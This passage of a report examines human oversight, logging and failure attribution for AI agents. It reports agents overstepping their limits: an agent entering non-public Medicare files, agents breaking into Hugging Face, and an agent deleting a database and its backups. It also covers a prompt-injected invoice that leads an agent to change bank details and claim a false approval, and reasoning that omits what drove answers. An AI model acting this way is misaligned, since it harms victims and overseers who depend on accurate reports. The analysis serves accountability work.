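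Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the testers doing badly. The testers were also in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. People guarding their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better for this safeguard to be worth relying on.

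Yan's experiment had 113 participants, none of whom worked in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, an airport trip and other errands. It took 18 actions, of which seven went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
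|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") in advance | 10.9 | About 40% |

The results are a little better than they look, because not all overreach is harmful. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many would have wanted. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions. But 35% let the assistant read their bank transactions, and the same share let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

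In the second arrangement, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the person, along with only three others, and people still approved the overreaching ones 46% of the time. Fewer requests did not lead to better decisions, at least in a session of about ten minutes. Fatigue cannot explain much of this. Many people may have thought that a helpful-looking action was fine.

Standing rules did worst because 81% of them had the assistant ask for approval, and people then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. A company that lets staff write their own rules could end up with hundreds of policies that look careful but all leave the decision to someone who is busy when the request arrives.

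*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving reviewers better information helps. In one example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this request cannot spot the problem.

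Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The approval rate was 43% with the exact details of the command, 33% when the screen also showed the user's original instructions and a full log, and 24% when the same facts were arranged to show the consequence of the action. The drop from 33% to 24% might be chance, since the study was small and exploratory.

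People took longer to decide when they had better information. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the arranged version. People also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. This trade-off seems worthwhile for a payment or a deletion, but probably not for every file an agent opens.

The catch rates in these experiments are hard to compare because the tasks, the people and the share of bad requests differed. Half of the requests were unsafe in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and more than a third were overreaching in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Real work is closer to Anthropic's design, so a deployer who quotes a catch rate of 76% from an experiment with many attacks should expect a lower rate from a reviewer who sees one attack a month.

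### Reviewers who feel sure

A reviewer's own opinion of how carefully she checked is not strong evidence either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

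Time was a better indicator. People spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they found the mistake and about six on the others. This doesn't prove that a minimum review time would help, because finding a mistake also creates work, and reviewers can wait out a timer without checking anything. But approving a twelve-step task in four seconds is good evidence that the reviewer didn't check it.

People were more careful after a visible failure, though perhaps not for long. They caught half of the hidden mistakes that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only one in eleven when a flawless task came in between. The samples were small, but if the pattern holds, a reviewer's attention depends partly on what she saw last, which is a good reason to plant errors regularly instead of once a year.

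More information can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in the usual long list of an agent's steps. According to Hossain and colleagues, the redesigned display in that study helped people find errors faster but gave them false confidence.

### Green's objection to human oversight

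Before companies had agents like these, governments were requiring people to oversee algorithmic decisions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the public policy scholar Ben Green (2022) argued that the evidence was against the assumption that people could do this. He also argued that such policies cause harm because they make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability by pointing to the person in the loop.

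Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. More recently, he has pointed out that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* argues that testing before launch will miss some failures, because nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so a person has to judge the agent while it runs. This is true, but it shows only that human oversight is necessary, and people may still do it badly.

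A better reply is that how well oversight works depends on its design. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved less than half as many unsafe requests with the best screen as with the worst. Yan's participants stopped most of the overreach when they approved every action, which is much better than no review. Green could accept all of this, since he asks for evidence, which some designs may be able to supply.

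Automatic checks are another way to stop an agent in time, and Anthropic's did much better than its human testers. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the check missed 17%. Often it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. It makes sense to let software handle routine actions so that people can concentrate on the few serious ones, as long as the company doesn't describe the software's decisions as human approval.

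Green's argument still holds as a rule about the burden of proof. A company that relies on a human reviewer should have to show that the reviewer catches the errors that matter, given the screen and workload that reviewer has. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system, but it doesn't set the share of errors they must catch.

### How many reviewers 200 agents need

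Workload is the easiest part to check because it takes only arithmetic. Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, for a total of 6,000. If a filter refers 2% of those actions to a person, there are 120 requests to review each hour. At three minutes each, they take 360 minutes, so the company needs six reviewers working without a break.

Six would not be enough in practice. Requests arrive irregularly, and reviewers with no spare time can never clear the backlog from a busy spell, so the queue keeps growing. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely, gives these average waits before a review begins:

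| Reviewers | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 7 | 86% | Nearly 2 minutes |
| 8 | 75% | About half a minute |

Even with eight reviewers, a decision takes about three and a half minutes on average. This is fine if the agent has to wait for the answer, but if it carries on in the meantime, the whole delay counts towards the timing condition. Keeping eight reviewers on duty day and night would take about 34 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness.

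A company with three reviewers could keep up with requests by limiting each review to 90 seconds. It would see the saving in its budget immediately, but it wouldn't see any drop in the catch rate until someone tested it.

A dangerous action goes ahead if either the filter or the reviewers miss it. If the filter refers 83% of dangerous actions and the reviewers stop 76% of those, together they stop 63% of all dangerous actions. If the reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, that share falls to 11%. Both calculations combine figures from different systems, so they illustrate the problem but don't predict any company's results.

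Referring more actions to people can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* models a reviewer who becomes less careful with each request, and finds that the safest policy refers fewer actions than the maximum. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people, and it depends on how quickly reviewers tire. Yan's sessions were too short to settle that, but the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that the effect could be large.

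*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or add reviewers. The decision should be automatic, because a manager with a deadline will be tempted to ask the reviewers to hurry.

### What a deployer has to demonstrate

A company needs to test its stop button to show that it works. It can give an agent a harmless batch of tasks, deliberately introduce a fault in the agent, and start a clock at the first wrong action. The clock should stop when the affected systems record no further actions, not when somebody presses the button. The company should also report how many actions went through in that time and what state the half-finished work was in. It should run at least one drill without warning at night or on a weekend.

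For each kind of action, the company can then compare how long its slowest drill took with how long it takes for harm to become permanent. If people need eleven minutes to stop an agent and its mistakes become permanent in nine seconds, the company can't rely on stopping the agent as a control for that action. It has to make the agent wait for approval, make the action reversible, or remove the agent's permission to take it.

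The company should also test its backups by restoring one to a separate system and recording how long this takes and how old the newest data is. PocketOS would have learned from a single attempt that its latest usable copy was three months old. On a copy of the system, someone should try to delete the backups with the agent's credentials, because the agent at PocketOS accidentally deleted the company's backups that way.

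The company can test whether it can withdraw an agent's permissions by revoking them all and then asking a tester to regain access using only the files the agent can read. If the tester finds a forgotten token in a configuration file, the company can fix a problem that no list of official permissions would have shown.

To test its approval process, the company should plant errors in the reviewers' normal queue and count how many they catch. The errors should resemble the agent's likely failures, including requests that look harmless by themselves, and a block behind the approval screen should stop any that are approved from running. The company should also count how many safe requests reviewers refuse, since a reviewer who refuses everything would have a perfect catch rate.

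A handful of planted errors proves very little, because a reviewer who misses four in ten would still catch five out of five about once in thirteen tests. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is precise enough for a board to decide whether it is acceptable for payments. The company should report results from the end of a shift separately, because a reviewer who stops reading late in the shift can still have a good average.

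## What a log can prove about an agent's failure

Some errors will get past even a careful reviewer, and the company then has to work out from its records what went wrong. The building contractor that paid £18,000 to a thief has four separate questions to answer: what the agents did, who allowed it, what caused the loss, and why the model treated a line in an invoice as an instruction.

A complete log can establish what the agents did and who allowed it. It also provides evidence about the cause of a failure, though people can disagree about how to interpret it, and it reveals very little about the model's reasons. A company that says "we log everything" may therefore have answered only part of what a customer or a board wants to know.

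### Who&When, a test on 184 failures

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tests how well a language model can find the cause of a failure in a log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed to answer a research question. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs, some as long as 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a system with five hand-designed agents.

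Three experts read the logs and named the agent responsible, the step where it made the decisive error, and the reason. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several such errors, the earliest one counts. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. The experts discussed these until everyone agreed, then checked each other's work. This took them 84 hours in total, or just under half an hour per log, partly because they had to visit the websites that the agents had used.

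The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops when it finds a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

The all-at-once method named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, and the step-by-step method named the right step most often, 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over logs with and without the correct answer to the research question. Random guessing would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12% of the time, so even the best method was barely better than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero.

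The methods were more useful for rougher questions. The all-at-once method came within five steps of the error in 43% of the Magentic-One logs, so an engineer would at least know where to start reading. All three methods also identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures overall. A company could use such results to decide which agent to repair first, even if it couldn't trust them about any single failure.

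The experiment doesn't show how well human investigators would do, because the experts' answers served as the answer key. Investigators with full access to a company's systems could rerun a step, look in the databases and question the engineers. Nobody had tried to deceive the agents or tamper with the logs. The answer always had to be an agent, so an IT department that never turned on an approval step couldn't be blamed.

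### Better methods, and some flattering benchmarks

Newer methods find the right step much more often. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents a log as a graph of how the steps influenced each other. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the failure back from the wrong final answer, pick up to four suspect steps, and ask a model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. The table compares how often each method found the decisive step without knowing the correct answer to the task:

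| Method and model | Published | Short logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | May 2025 | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| A2P, GPT-4o (as reported in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*) | 2025 | 47.5% | 29.3% |
| Influence graph, Claude Opus 5 (*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*) | August 2026 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
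| Error propagation, GPT-4o (Liao and colleagues) | October 2026 | 50.0% | 32.8% |

Recent models also do fairly well without a special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found the step in 39.3% of hand-crafted logs, and that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1%. But these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 logs, of which 39.3% would be 11, so the comparison with the table is weak.

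An engineer can work with a method that is right a third of the time, because she will check its suggestion before changing anything. But a company shouldn't tell a customer or a regulator which agent caused a loss based on such a method alone. For a serious failure, it can have a person read the log, since the experts needed about half an hour. Automatic methods make more sense for the hundreds of small failures that nobody would otherwise look into.

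Some benchmarks produce much higher scores, and a buyer should be wary of them. Human annotation is slow, so researchers have started planting errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted a known error into successful runs and kept those that then failed, so they know exactly where each error is.

But planting an error can leave clues that a real failure wouldn't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of runs with planted errors, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the error. Picking the last step with reasoning would find the error 99.7% of the time. If a vendor advertises a high score, the buyer should ask how well a simple rule like this does on the same logs.

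### Logs that leave out what the agent read

A low score doesn't necessarily mean the method is bad. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, point out that a poor record and a poor method produce the same number. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, separated the two by keeping the method the same and changing the record. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems and recorded everything, including the exact text each agent received. Then they hid parts of the record from the model that was looking for the cause:

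| What the model could see | Found the agent | Found the step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its settings | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Only the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |

Including inputs in the log made the biggest difference to finding the step that caused the failure. Letting the model rerun the system from a suspicious step helped less, raising step accuracy from 30% to 33%. The Who&When logs contain mostly outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of them a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause. Some of the poor results from 2025 were therefore due to the logs.

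The contractor would have the same problem with a log of outputs. The log would show that the accounts-payable agent wrote "checked and approved" and that the payment agent sent the money. It wouldn't show the false line in the invoice, so the accounts-payable agent would seem to have made up the approval.

### Four records of the stolen payment

A trace meant for accountability needs to show who the agent was working for and what it had permission to do, which a trace meant for debugging can leave out. Each record should identify the agent instance, the person it acts for, the permission it relies on, its inputs and their sources, the tool call and its result, any handoff, and the model version.

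Suppose the contractor had recorded all this on 3 June. It had issued a permission, P-7, to read invoices, compare them with purchase orders and pass on those that match. The agent instance AP-2 was acting for the finance director, and the model version was the same throughout. Its four records might look like this:

| | What the agent did | Input and source | Permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
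| 1 | Opened the invoice | Email attachment from outside the company | P-7 | Invoice for £18,000 |
| 2 | Saved new bank details | Last line of the invoice | None | Supplier's account changed |
| 3 | Looked up the purchase order | Order number on the invoice | P-7 | Match |
| 4 | Passed the invoice to payment agent PAY-1 | Results of records 2 and 3 | P-7, but no approval for a payment above £10,000 | PAY-1 accepted it as "checked and approved" |

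Record 2 shows that the new bank details came from outside the company and that no permission covered the change. The shared login allowed the change anyway. Record 4 shows that the agent claimed an approval nobody had given. An investigator could establish both findings without any theory of how language models work.

The log also needs to record the version of each input's source. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test in which an agent's outdated instruction file lets invoices under $50,000 skip a review by the procurement department, although the company's current limit is $25,000. Because the agent follows the file, a $45,000 invoice skips the review. If the log recorded only that the agent had read its payment instructions, an investigator might open the corrected file a month later and conclude that the agent had ignored it.

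### What the Model Context Protocol leaves to each company

The contractor's records have to come from several programs, including the mailbox, the purchasing system and the payment system, which may all have different suppliers. Many agents connect to these programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (IAPP, September 2026) that MCP's latest release gives companies central control over which agents can reach which systems. But according to the article's summary, MCP "lacks built-in tracing and logging standards".

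The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, largely supports this, though the point about tracing needs a qualification. According to Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026), the standard now fixes the names of the fields that carry a trace's identifier from one program to the next. If the mailbox and the purchasing system both use these fields, the contractor can join their records into a single sequence. The contractor still has to make sure that each program keeps records and decide what goes in them.

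The Model Context Protocol (2026) is also phasing out its Logging feature. Its recommended replacements are the program's error output or OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the old feature sent log messages from a tool's server to the agent's side. Deprecated features remain available for at least twelve months. Losing this one probably matters little for accountability, because the server's developers decided which messages to send.

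A shared identifier shows that two records belong to the same task but not who approved the task, so the contractor would have to add that itself. If the tool belongs to another company, the contractor also needs a contract that entitles it to that company's records. Without one, the contractor could trace the failure only as far as its own last message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that some failures arise between the agents of different organisations, where no single organisation's controls reach.

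### How to detect changes to a log

After a theft, some people who could edit the log may have a reason to. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such edits, though it doesn't prevent them. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the text changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can in practice construct a different text with the same fingerprint.

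The log links its records by including each fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

*h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)*

Here *H* is the hash function and *h(i)* is the fingerprint stored with record *i*. The first record uses an agreed starting value in place of an earlier fingerprint.

Say an IT manager is embarrassed about the shared login and edits record 2, so that the new bank details seem to come from the finance manager. These fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones:

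| Record | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | 7c09 | 53be |
| 3 | e2b5 | 08d1 |
| 4 | 19d8 | c67a |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that its fingerprints no longer match the stored ones from record 2 onwards. But a manager who can edit the records may also be able to replace the stored fingerprints with the recalculated ones, and then the log passes this check. The auditor can still detect the edit if she has a copy of the original last fingerprint, 19d8, because the edited log ends in c67a.

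She needs that copy even more if he deletes the end of the log. Without records 3 and 4, records 1 and 2 still match their fingerprints, and nothing in the log shows that it was ever longer. So the contractor should regularly send its latest fingerprint to someone outside the company, such as its auditor. The fingerprint takes one line and reveals nothing about the invoices. If the contractor sends it every midnight, someone could still rewrite that day's records before then, so a company with fast agents should send it more often.

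Even an intact chain with an outside copy doesn't prove that the log is complete. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a token that nobody knew it could use. If a company logs only actions taken through its official tools, an action like that leaves no record, and the chain still passes verification. An intact chain also doesn't prove that the records were accurate when they were written.

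To look for missing records, the company has to compare the log with something the agent's software doesn't write. The contractor could take three months of bank statements and look for the log record behind every payment. A payment with no record would be a more serious finding than a broken fingerprint, because it would mean the agents, or someone using their login, can spend money without the log recording it.

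### Two definitions of the cause

Investigators can disagree about the cause of a failure even when the log is complete and accurate. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. In the theft of the £18,000, that error was the accounts-payable agent's decision to save the new bank details. If it had kept the old ones, the money would have gone to the scaffolder.

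Chen and colleagues use a different rule. If a later agent had the job of catching the mistake, they attribute the failure to the step where that agent missed it, because the task was still recoverable until then. The payment agent should have held back the £18,000 but accepted the word "approved", so under this rule it is at fault.

Both answers are reasonable, and they would lead to different repairs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that each failure has one correct attribution, and finds that language models do much better when the scoring accepts several answers. Chen's annotators disagreed at first even though they were all following the same rule. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

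The contractor can learn more by testing each suspected cause. It could disconnect the agents from the real payment system and give them the invoice 100 times with the false line and 100 times without it. If the accounts-payable agent saves new bank details in 90 of the runs with the line and in none of the runs without it, the line clearly made the difference. The contractor could also repeat the test with the payment system's approval step turned on. If that step holds back every payment, its absence was also a cause, although a search for a faulty agent would have missed it under either definition.

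Such tests need the same model, instructions and stored memories that the agent had on the day of the theft. That's a good reason to record all three, and to run the tests before the provider retires the model.

### Why the model chose it

The tests can show that the line in the invoice changed what the agent did, but not why the model followed it. The model's written reasoning, if the log contains it, may not be the real explanation. For example, the reasoning may be that the supplier has moved to a new bank and the finance manager has confirmed it.

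*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning is reliable. Researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But the test shows that reasoning can read well and still leave out what decided the answer.

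In 2026, Zheng and colleagues asked small open-weight models to find the faulty step in a log, and also trained a simple classifier to find it from the models' internal activity. On the short logs, one model with seven billion parameters named the right step at most 14% of the time, while the classifier reading its internal activity found it 48% of the time. The classifier was trained on solved examples, which may explain part of the difference, and the models were judging other agents' work rather than explaining their own. Still, the result suggests that a model's answer can leave out relevant information that the model contains.

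The contractor should treat any written reasoning as a list of things to check, as with the PocketOS agent's confession. In its report to the board, the contractor can then write that the false line led the agent to change the account in 90 of 100 trials, but it shouldn't write that the agent "believed" the finance manager had approved the payment.

### From causes to shares of responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to turn records like these into a calculation of who is responsible. They start with each party's causal contribution to the harm:

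*contribution = probability of the harm − probability of the harm without that party's decisions*

A party is responsible in proportion to its contribution to the harm, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen that harm. Foreseeability depends on what a well-informed person in that role should have expected, so a party can't escape responsibility by failing to read the documentation. Any remaining responsibility goes to the institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation.

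Suppose the theft was certain to succeed with the contractor's setup. If the approval step had been on, the finance manager might still have approved the false invoice, say 20% of the time, so the IT department's contribution is 0.8. If the agents' supplier had included a filter for suspicious instructions, the theft might have succeeded 60% of the time, so the supplier's contribution is 0.4. If both should have foreseen the theft, the IT department bears twice as much responsibility as the supplier.

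The calculation is useful mainly because it forces people to state their assumptions. It also directs attention to the IT department and the supplier, whom a search for the faulty agent would miss. But almost every number in it is a judgement. The log doesn't contain the 20% or the 60%, and Hu and colleagues describe causal contribution as "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity". Somebody also has to decide what a supplier should have foreseen in January, and how much weight to give legal, moral and professional duties, which the proposal treats as separate dimensions.

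The supplier would dispute the 60%, and a different estimate could halve its share. So a company shouldn't present such a result as a measurement. It can use the calculation to prepare its case and leave the decision to a forum that can hear both sides.

### What full logging costs in privacy and storage

A log of everything an agent reads will contain a lot of data that nobody should keep. An agent that handles complaints reads customers' addresses and sometimes details of their illnesses, and one that runs payroll reads everyone's salary. Copying all of this into a log creates a second store of sensitive data, which is attractive to thieves and often accessible to more engineers than the original.

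Storage is the smaller problem. The company with 200 agents that each perform 30 actions an hour logs 6,000 actions an hour. If each record includes 200 kilobytes of text, about as much as a short book, the log grows by 1.2 gigabytes an hour, or roughly 10.5 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year's records costs about $210 a month. The company could reduce this considerably by storing each document once and referring to it by its fingerprint, since agents repeatedly read the same instructions and messages.

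A company may have to delete personal data, but a hash chain is designed to expose deletions. The company can resolve this by storing the sensitive text outside the chain and putting only its fingerprint in the record. It can then delete a customer's message and still verify every record around it. If the text is short, such as an account number, someone could recover it by calculating the fingerprint of every possible account number and looking for a match. Adding a secret random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the company deletes that value along with the text.

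After the deletion, an investigator can see that the agent read something at 9.14 a.m. but not what it read. The company has to decide how long it needs to keep the text. One reference point is the six-month minimum that the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems, but a better one is how long the company takes to discover its own failures. The contractor learned of the theft only after six weeks. If it had deleted its invoice text after 30 days to protect privacy, it would have had four intact records but no way to read the line that cost it £18,000.

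## Finding out and telling those affected, in the Australian Medicare case

The building contractor discovered its £18,000 loss because the scaffolding firm rang to ask for the money. If an agent harms people who don't notice, they won't contact the deployer, so the deployer has to discover the harm itself and tell them, since they may have no other way of finding out.

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model, and had asked the agent for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figure and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take", according to the company's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*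 (2026) reproduces at length. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records.

### Who knew what, and when

The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in order. The main dates, in Australian time, are:

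| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. (18 June in San Francisco) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
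| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it, 83 days in all. If its staff knew before 12 August, the first delay was shorter and the second longer.

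The second delay is harder to excuse, because anyone else could have used the weakness in the portal until the evening of 15 September. For 29 days, OpenAI knew about the weakness while Services Australia did not.

The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for nine days. One official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A deployer therefore can't assume that if it tells one victim, everyone else who needs to know will find out.

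### How the companies found out

Two other disclosures from the same summer help put the 54 days in context. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

| Incident | Agents acted | Deployer knew | Longest possible delay | How it came to light |
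|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI searched its old records |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | About four months | Anthropic announced it |

The nine days are little evidence of how well OpenAI's monitoring works, even though they look much better than the 54, because the victim had already announced the attack. The Medicare discovery also depended on Hugging Face. OpenAI began searching its earlier training and test runs only after the Hugging Face incident, and might not have looked in August if Hugging Face had missed the intruders.

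Services Australia had not noticed the breach. Jane Hume, deputy leader of the opposition Liberal Party, called it alarming that the government learned of the hack only from OpenAI, according to SBS News' *Jane Hume says 'we're missing the point' on OpenAI Medicare breach* (2026). That is a fair criticism of the agency's defences. The public also depended entirely on OpenAI's willingness to look for this breach and then disclose it.

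OpenAI's handling of another incident gave reason to doubt that willingness. In early September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stayed quiet about this for weeks. On 5 September OpenAI admitted the episode and promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By then the Medicare breach had been in OpenAI's internal records for at least 24 days, and Services Australia got its email five days later, on 10 September.

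### Was OpenAI right to wait for more facts?

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the October hearing that staff had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, so they looked for technical contacts and did not contact a minister.

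These reasons deserve some weight. OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions" of runs, many of which must have looked odd without harming anyone. A company that reports every suspicion will waste other people's time and may start a panic. OpenAI emailed an address meant for reports of security weaknesses and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. No rule required it to report at all. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such cases, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

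OpenAI's account was still changing after four weeks of checking. Its email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) gave a fuller account on 28 September, and the text reproduced by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Between those dates, officials had briefed their minister with the earlier version. OpenAI may simply have learned more in those 18 days, which is an argument for sending a short notice early and correcting it later.

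According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* (in Russian, citing ABC), assistant minister Andrew Charlton said a report should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was none of these. Timeliness and completeness conflict if both are required of a single message. Kwon's revised policy puts speed first. He told the hearing that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

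### What the hearing could and could not obtain

OpenAI had already apologised in writing on terms it chose, but at the hearing the questions came from a parliamentary committee of 12 members from several parties. This is much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, with the committee as the forum. Kwon called the response "not good enough", accepted that OpenAI should have gone to ministers, and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The last point is especially useful because a company would be unlikely to volunteer it about its victim, and it shows how much the discovery of a breach can depend on the deployer.

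He also made claims that others can check later. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He credited this monitoring with letting OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. That is better evidence than a promise, but it is one case, and the 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI.

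OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon was senior enough to speak for the company, so the committee may have lost more publicity than information through Altman's absence. A bigger weakness is that Kwon, in his reported answers, described what "people" at OpenAI thought without identifying who decided to wait or who could have overruled that person.

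The committee also had to accept much of the company's account without being able to check it. Services Australia staff compared OpenAI's description of the breach with the agency's own server logs, but nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable record of when its employees first understood what had happened. The date of 12 August presumably comes from the company too. To check that date, a forum would need the internal ticket, the messages around it, and some assurance that nobody had edited them.

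The tabled emails showed the delays inside the government day by day, which the hearing could not. A committee looking into a deployer should ask for the same kind of documents, because people writing to colleagues in September had less reason to make their account look better than a witness did in October.

### What consequences followed

OpenAI chose most of the immediate consequences itself. It promised help for the affected agencies, an Australian task force, and money for cyber defence from a US$1 billion global fund, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. It also blocked live internet access in the research environments involved. A government task force looked at whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, but official sources told ABC early on that they thought this unlikely.

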